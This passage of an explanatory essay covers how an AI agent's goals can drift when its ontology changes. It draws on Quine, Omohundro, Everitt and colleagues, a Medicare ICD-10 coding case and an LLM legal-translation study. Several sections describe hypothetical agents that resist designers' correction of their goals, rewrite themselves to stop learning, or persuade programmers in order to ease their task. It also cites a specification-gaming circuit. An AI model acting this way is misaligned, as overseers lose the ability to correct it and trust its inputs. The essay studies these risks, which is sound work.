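Flint finds this hard to believe, because people extend their concepts according to what they want. At a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have extended "licensed" in more than one sensible way, and they chose one that suited their purposes. But the labels in the argument cover only factual questions, so it is unclear how the method could have learned about anyone's purposes. Robert Miles defends a related claim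 in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*. Flint presents the result as a reason to doubt that such a method exists, and doesn't derive a formal contradiction.

One commenter rejects the first premise, arguing that the true boundary need not settle every case. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" if, say, a machine had taken the diamond apart and rebuilt it molecule by molecule. A planner could then choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe.

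Flint argues that a reporter has to understand people's values even to know when to stop. Suppose a robot surgeon could turn a diamond or a dog into its mirror image. The diamond would still be a good diamond, but the dog would look healthy and then starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. The reporter would have to know that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond, and someone who had never heard of the problem would not think to label such cases. Designers could have the reporter refuse to judge any mirrored object, but other unfamiliar changes would raise the same difficulty.

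The commenter's reply seems right for the diamond, since a guard usually has ordinary ways to protect it. It is weaker for the dog, because nothing about the mirrored dog looks ambiguous. A reporter that labelled every unfamiliar change as ambiguous would be safe but would also rule out many harmless plans.

The second and fourth premises are also very hard to satisfy. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a wrong "yes", the chance that the first 100 rounds are all correct is about 37%. Flint concedes that perfect accuracy is unrealistic. Another commenter suggests that the reporter should become less confident as it moves away from the original labels. Its new answers could then no longer serve as certain labels, and the argument would fail. So Flint's argument counts against a guarantee that extends without limit, but not against a reporter that is useful slightly beyond the easy cases.

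### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

Flint and the commenters mostly assume that a translation can be right or wrong, at least in clear cases. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that even unlimited evidence about what people say would fit several translations. He imagines a linguist studying an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, so "undetached rabbit part" fits the same evidence.

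The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the question uses the speaker's word for "same", which the linguist also has to translate. If that word means "part of the same rabbit as", the speaker's answers also fit translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals can fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. This claim goes further than Putnam's permutations, because Quine thought two manuals could give translations of the same sentence that are not even roughly equivalent.

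Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, so translation is no worse off than physics. Quine replied that there are physical facts beyond our evidence, but no facts about correct translation beyond what people are disposed to say and do. If Chomsky is right, there may be a correct translation that nobody can identify.

Quine's argument concerns what remains unsettled after every possible inspection, so it doesn't apply to the two reporters in the vault, since people who opened the vault would say that the diamond was gone. The problem he describes need not affect an agent whose goal is to have a rabbit in the garden, because any plan that brings in a rabbit also brings in its parts. As with Newtonian mass, it matters only when the agent would act differently under the remaining translations. People may then be able to say which action they prefer even if they can't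 say which translation is correct.

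## Whether goals stay stable when the ontology changes

An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to keep wanting them, because a future version that wanted something else would probably make fewer. Several writers have concluded that capable agents will protect their goals from change. After its ontology changes, however, the agent acts on a translation of its goal. If the translation is wrong, the agent may pursue a different goal even though it tried to keep the old one.

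### Why agents would preserve their goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that self-improving AI systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them would protect these functions from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. This change would be terrible by the agent's original goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats goal preservation as a candidate *convergent* goal, one that helps achieve a very wide range of other goals, and names Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the most prominent advocates of this idea. The argument applies only to *final* goals, which the agent values for their own sake, because an agent will readily drop a subgoal if it finds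 a better way to achieve its final goal.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, none of which is a change of ontology. An agent might want to have a different utility function stored inside it, might delete a part of its function that takes up a lot of memory and that it never expects to use, or might add a preference for retribution to deter others.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent can rewrite its utility function or its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) at every step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and utility one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is below 1. They compare three ways in which an agent could value a plan:

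| Type of agent | Scores the future with | Expects future actions to follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | seeks to change its goal |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent to changes |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | avoids harmful changes |

In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that playing properly earns 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. A hedonistic agent values the command at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and uses it. An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing well even if it modifies itself, so it values both options at 5 and might use the command by accident.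 A realistic agent predicts that its altered self would stop trying to win. If that self earned 0.1 per step by the original utility function, the realistic agent would value the command at only 1 and would not use it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under the original utility function in all the situations the agent actually reaches.

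*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so never fails to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about rationality in general, and an agent that cares only about the present step does seem to have no reason to preserve its goal. But the theorem covers agents that already judge the whole future by their present utility function, so they would rate a harmful change of goal poorly before making it.

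### The goal has to keep its meaning

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the utility function takes a history of actions and observations as input, and the possible actions and observations never change. The utility function therefore still assigns a number to every history, however much the agent revises its beliefs about the hidden world. This means the theorem covers changes of ontology only for goals about actions and observations, because those terms remain defined when the ontology changes.

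The proof depends on a realistic agent being able to score futures with its original utility function. The agent rejects a new function by comparing the scores of the future in which it makes the change and the future in which it doesn't. After Arbital's diamond maximizer discovers nuclei, it can't score either future, because its original function counts type-6 atoms and its new predictions don't represent anything as a type-6 atom. Keeping the original function wouldn't help, because the agent couldn't use it to choose an action. The agent has to adopt a replacement, and the theorem doesn't determine which one.

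### From translation errors to a changed goal

The argument that goals can change anyway has four premises:

1. The agent's goal uses terms from its old ontology.
2. After the ontology changes, the agent acts on a translation of the goal.
3. The available translations are partial, leave several readings open, or are wrong in places.
4. An agent that optimises strongly tends to end up in states where its translation errs.

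If all four hold, the agent can come to pursue a different goal without ever deciding to change it.

The first premise does not apply to percept-based goals, though they have the drawback described earlier. A designer could also avoid the premise by defining the goal indirectly, as making whatever the programmers meant by "diamond". Discovering the nucleus would then change the agent's beliefs about what its goal requires, but not the goal. However, "programmer" also belongs to an ontology. A hypothetical example on Arbital is an agent whose definition says that programmers consist of carbon atoms, but which can find only quantum fields. An indirect goal leaves fewer terms to translate, but those terms matter more.

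The second premise is hard to avoid. If the new model only adds things, such as another moon of Jupiter, the translation is trivial because every old term keeps its meaning. Otherwise, even an agent that keeps its old model to assign value has to translate its predictions back into the old terms.

There is plenty of evidence for the third premise. Matching systems miss some terms and mismatch others, formal conditions let wrong translations through, and Newtonian "mass" has two good candidate translations. One objection, which seems right, is that choosing between readings the old goal left open is not an error. If the old goal never settled whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, an agent that decides to count it has completed its goal rather than changed it. This would mean that only translations that get clear cases wrong change the goal in the full sense.

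Still, the designers may not have wanted such a choice, and it may be hard to undo. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a misspecified initial utility function. An agent that has just settled on a reading of "carbon" would have the same reason to resist correction, so its drive to preserve its goals can make a translation error permanent.

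Wanting to keep a goal doesn't give an agent a way to tell which translation preserves it. Omohundro expects agents to deliberate carefully before they modify themselves, and such care helps an agent avoid mistakes it can recognise. But to recognise a mistranslation, the agent needs something to check the translation against. The old goal assigns no values to the new states, and a wrong translation can pass the logical tests.

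### Two illustrations

Both illustrations use invented numbers. They show how small translation errors could matter, first through repetition and then through optimisation.

Translation errors compound over repeated changes of ontology. Suppose again that each change leaves 95% of the agent's terms correctly translated, with independent errors. After five changes, 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the terms are still intact, but a goal that uses four terms has only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of keeping all of them intact.

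Real errors may well not be independent. After five changes, 95% of the terms survive if the same difficult terms go wrong every time, but only 75% survive if each change damages a different 5%. Errors don't compound if the agent keeps its original goal and translates it directly into each new ontology, although this may be harder when the newest ontology is very unlike the first.

Choosing the highest-valued option can magnify a small translation error. Suppose an agent has to fill a warehouse with one of 1,000 materials. Its translation gives 999 of them their correct values, which are evenly spread from 0 to 0.9. The last material is worthless, but one wrong correspondence gives it a value of 1. The agent would choose the worthless material one time in a thousand if it picked at random, but it chooses it every time if it picks the highest value. It then gets 0 instead of 0.9, although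 99.9% of its translation is correct.

The wrong correspondence matters only because it gives the worthless material the highest translated value. If that value were 0.5, the agent would never choose the material. If the error instead made the best material look worthless, the agent would take the second best and lose about 0.001. The agent can protect itself by optimising less. If it picked at random from the hundred materials with the highest translated values, it would have a 1% chance of choosing the worthless one and would get about 0.85 on average.

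The fourth premise therefore requires an error that overrates a state the agent can reach by enough to rank it above every correctly valued one. If the errors are small in every state, the loss is small too. But more errors make a bad one more likely. With 50 wrong correspondences, each with an independent 2% chance of ranking a state at the top, the probability that at least one does so is about 64%.

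The evidence that strong optimisers find such states is mostly indirect. Everitt and colleagues warn that highly intelligent agents may find unexpected ways of optimising a function. They cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit produced a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers. The circuit scored well on the researchers' chosen measure but was not what they wanted.

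### Medicare's payment rules in a new vocabulary

Institutions also have to carry rules from one vocabulary to another, and some measure the results. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays hospitals for each inpatient stay according to the stay's payment group. Software called a grouper assigns the group from codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. On 1 October 2015, these codes changed from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10). Officials had to rewrite the grouper's rules in the new codes, aiming to keep each case in the same group. They therefore had a clear criterion for a correct translation, which an agent in an ontological crisis usually lacks.

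*Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital Payments* (Mills, Butler et al., 2011) reports that the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to 69,000 and procedure codes from about 3,800 to 72,000. Most of the new codes only add detail, which the rewritten rules can ignore, but old distinctions that disappear are harder to handle.

*Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare* (2015), by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives an example about depression. ICD-9 had one code for unspecified major depression, which counted as a complication and could raise the payment, and another for other depressive disorders, which didn't. ICD-10 has a single code, F32.9, for both. The code that didn't count appeared in about 50 of every 1,000 records, and the other in about 5. CMS therefore didn't count F32.9 as a complication, which was wrong for about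 one in eleven of these patients.

Becker's ASC Review describes a study in which Boyd and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago sorted the mappings between old and new codes into five kinds. An old code could have an identical new one, split into several, merge with others, have no counterpart, or belong to a *convoluted* network, in which several old and new codes map to one another and the mappings from new to old don't match those from old to new. Convoluted mappings involved 36% of the codes overall, ranging from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* reports that they involved 25% of the codes and 30% of the payments in Illinois Medicaid data on internal medicine.

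The effect on Medicare's payments was nevertheless small. Mills and colleagues took about 10.9 million hospital stays from 2009, translated their codes into ICD-10, and compared two ways of assigning payment groups with the original assignments:

| Method | Patients in a different group | Change in total payments |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rules in ICD-10 | 1.68% | +0.05% |
| Map the new codes back to ICD-9 and keep the old rules | 3.66% | −0.34% |

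Payments for these stays totaled about $119 billion, so the changes amount to roughly $60 million and $400 million. The rewritten rules hardly changed the total because increases and decreases nearly cancelled. CMS later estimated that 0.41% of cases moved to a higher-paying group and 0.66% to a lower-paying one, and that total payments fell by 0.04%.

The records had to be translated too, because no large set of ICD-10 records existed. The ICD-9 code for implanting a radioactive element, for instance, doesn't specify the part of the body and has 263 possible translations. If the main diagnosis was about the prostate, the program chose the code for the prostate. For about 19% of the code translations, the record didn't determine the choice, so the program picked at random. These random choices could not affect the payment group, since the rewritten rules ignored any detail that ICD-9 lacked.

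Cruder methods of translating the records gave much worse results in CMS's analysis:

| Translation of the records | Cases in a different group |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.07% |
| Without the special rules for procedures | 3.5% |
| Without allowing one old code to become several new ones | 4.5% |
| Using only the ICD-9 to ICD-10 dictionary | 6.5% |

With the dictionary alone, eight payment groups disappeared, and in forty others at least half of the cases moved. The 6.5% average doesn't show these failures, which would matter greatly to an agent whose goal concerned one of the eight groups that disappeared.

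A pilot study suggests that even the small shifts can come from differences between coders rather than between vocabularies. Human coders recorded 100 cases in both vocabularies, and 20 seemed to change groups. In 18 of these, one coder had found clinical facts that the other had missed, and only two shifts came from the vocabularies. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* examined 3.4 billion real diagnoses across the 2015 switch and found no large changes in the prevalence of broad disease categories, although 11 of 17 categories had small breaks.

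These figures are reassuring about careful translation but say little about optimisation, because the estimates hold the hospitals' behaviour fixed. An earlier reform shows why that matters. In fiscal year 2008, Medicare introduced its present payment groups, which officials had intended to leave total spending unchanged. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals face inpatient Medicare payment cuts in FY 2011*, Medicare then sought to recover 5.8% for overpayments that it attributed to changes in how hospitals coded their patients. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, also described payment increases in the system as unintended. The American Hospital Association objected that patients were getting sicker. If Medicare was even partly right, hospitals that respond to a new classification can move spending far more than the classification does by itself. (The 2008 reform changed the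 groups on purpose, so it isn't a pure case of translation.)

### Similar structure, different decisions

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared translations by the decisions they lead to. They had nine language models each translate the same ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, joined by words such as "and" and "or". The top of each tree gives the legal consequence, such as the prohibition of a practice. This produced 90 trees, and 360 pairs of trees for the same provision.

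A language model then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees, Vernie and Grabmair took the most detailed conditions that both shared, and a program searched for every combination of answers that led the two trees to different decisions. If one tree exempts any police use of a technology, and another exempts it only when the police acquired the data lawfully, the program would return the case "police use, data not lawfully acquired". Each result includes only the conditions needed to produce the disagreement.

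Vernie and Grabmair excluded pairs in which the shared conditions covered so little of the trees that there was hardly anything to disagree about, which left 304 pairs. In about half of these, the two trees gave the same decision in every possible case. The others disagreed on anywhere from a few patterns to thousands. The number of disagreements was almost unrelated to the share of the trees that the comparison covered, with a rank correlation of 0.09.

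It is hard to judge a translated goal by how much of its structure matches. Two trees can share nearly all their conditions and still reach different decisions because they combine a few of them differently. Other structural differences cancel out and never affect a decision. Vernie and Grabmair could not check whether the matches were correct because no benchmark exists, and wrong matches could create or hide disagreements. They also gave the models only the text of each provision, without the guidelines or court decisions that a lawyer would consult.

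In one case, eight of the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. Four read the law enforcement clause as a separate exception, while the other four took the exception to require lawfully acquired data as well. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause, so the split reflects a gap in the original text, as with the carbon-14 question, and a more accurate translator could not have closed that gap.

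### Keeping the old model as evaluator

Medicare's second method directly tests the proposal to keep an old evaluator and describe new states in its terms. Even though the old rules stayed unchanged, 3.66% of patients ended up in a different group after their codes were translated from ICD-9 to ICD-10 and back. That was more than twice as many as when officials rewrote the rules.

Mills and colleagues explain that a map translates each code the same way everywhere, whereas people who rewrite the rules can choose a different translation for each payment group. About 5% of the new codes had several possible old equivalents, and the map used the one most common among inpatients, which was not always the closest in meaning. When they tried the map with another set of payment groups that it was not designed for, 4.90% of patients changed groups.

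An agent that keeps its old model needs a good map from the new model back to it, and the map may have to depend on the goal. The method works best when new states are just finer versions of old ones. It fails when the new ontology has dropped a distinction. For example, the code F32.9 doesn't specify which kind of depression a patient has. It also fails for states that the old model cannot describe. An optimising agent would also look for states that the map overrates, which the patients in the test did not do.

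### Acting only where translations agree

Another approach is to keep several translations and choose a plan that does well under all of them. The diamond maximizer could make its diamonds from carbon-12 alone, which counts as carbon on every reasonable reading. It would give up only about 1% of natural carbon. More formally, if U₁, U₂ and so on are the candidate utility functions, the agent could choose the plan p with the highest value of

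min(U₁(p), U₂(p), …).

Taking the minimum score across candidate translations requires a common scale and at least one good translation among the candidates. If one function runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the first will usually determine the minimum. A single absurd candidate can also rule out every sensible plan, and too narrow a set of candidates gives false confidence.

The law study shows how agreement between models can create false confidence. Under the directive on unfair contract terms, a term counts as not individually negotiated if a business drafted it in advance. Two of the models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, treated this standard case as the definition, although a term can qualify in other ways. The comparison revealed the two models' disagreement about the burden of proof but could not reveal the mistake they shared. Language models that learn from similar texts may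 share many such mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent translators.

### Asking people when translations disagree

Arbital recommends that an agent with several possible matches ask its programmers instead of optimising a probabilistic mixture, especially when the matches favour different strategies. The agent could phrase its questions using Vernie and Grabmair's method. They selected 148 representative disagreements and used a language model to turn each into a short story, such as one about a company that sells its face-analysis system to police forces. A lawyer can judge such a story without reading the trees. But the story may misrepresent the disagreement, and a tree can give the right answer in one case for the wrong reason.

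The agent can ask only if it notices that its translations disagree, so errors they all share remain. It also has to find the right people to ask, which again raises the problem of translating "programmer". Their answers may also be wrong, as the simulated users' answers were in the Interactive track.

The agent's incentives create another problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that if each answer replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it judges the future by its present function. Designers could avoid this by giving the agent a single utility function that already depends on the answers, so that learning changes its beliefs about what is valuable but not the function itself. Such an agent might still try to influence the answers, for example by persuading its programmers that graphite is a kind of diamond,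 which would make its task easier. Arbital suggests that the agent should treat the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact about what people meant, so that its actions cannot change them. How to build such an agent is an open question, and past meaning may not settle new cases like carbon-14.

### Rescuing the utility function

A more ambitious proposal is to *rescue* the utility function. When an old term turns out not to be fundamental, the agent looks for whatever plays its role in the new ontology, instead of concluding that nothing has value. In Arbital's human example, someone who learns that the world consists only of atoms may feel that it has no room for love or even for people. Arbital compares this person to an agent that values only diamonds made of fundamental carbon and discovers that there are none. The sensible response is to value people made of atoms.

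Arbital suggests identifying diamonds with a program that searches the agent's model for things matching a structural description and runs again whenever the model changes. It would look for things made of six particles of each of three kinds and bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. This would keep the goal attached to the right part of the model through many changes of representation. But the description fits only carbon-12, so a program that applied it strictly would exclude carbon's other isotopes.

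A rescue therefore requires judging which features of the old term mattered and, as with caloric, how close the fit must be. When two candidates fit about equally well, as with rest mass and relativistic mass, the agent must again compare translations or ask someone.

According to Arbital, developers may be able to avoid much of the difficulty in practice if they understand how the system represents the world and that representation doesn't change suddenly. They could then inspect each update and correct the goal before the agent acts on it. This would stop working if updates came faster than people could read them, or if the model became too opaque for anyone to tell which parts of it represent diamonds.
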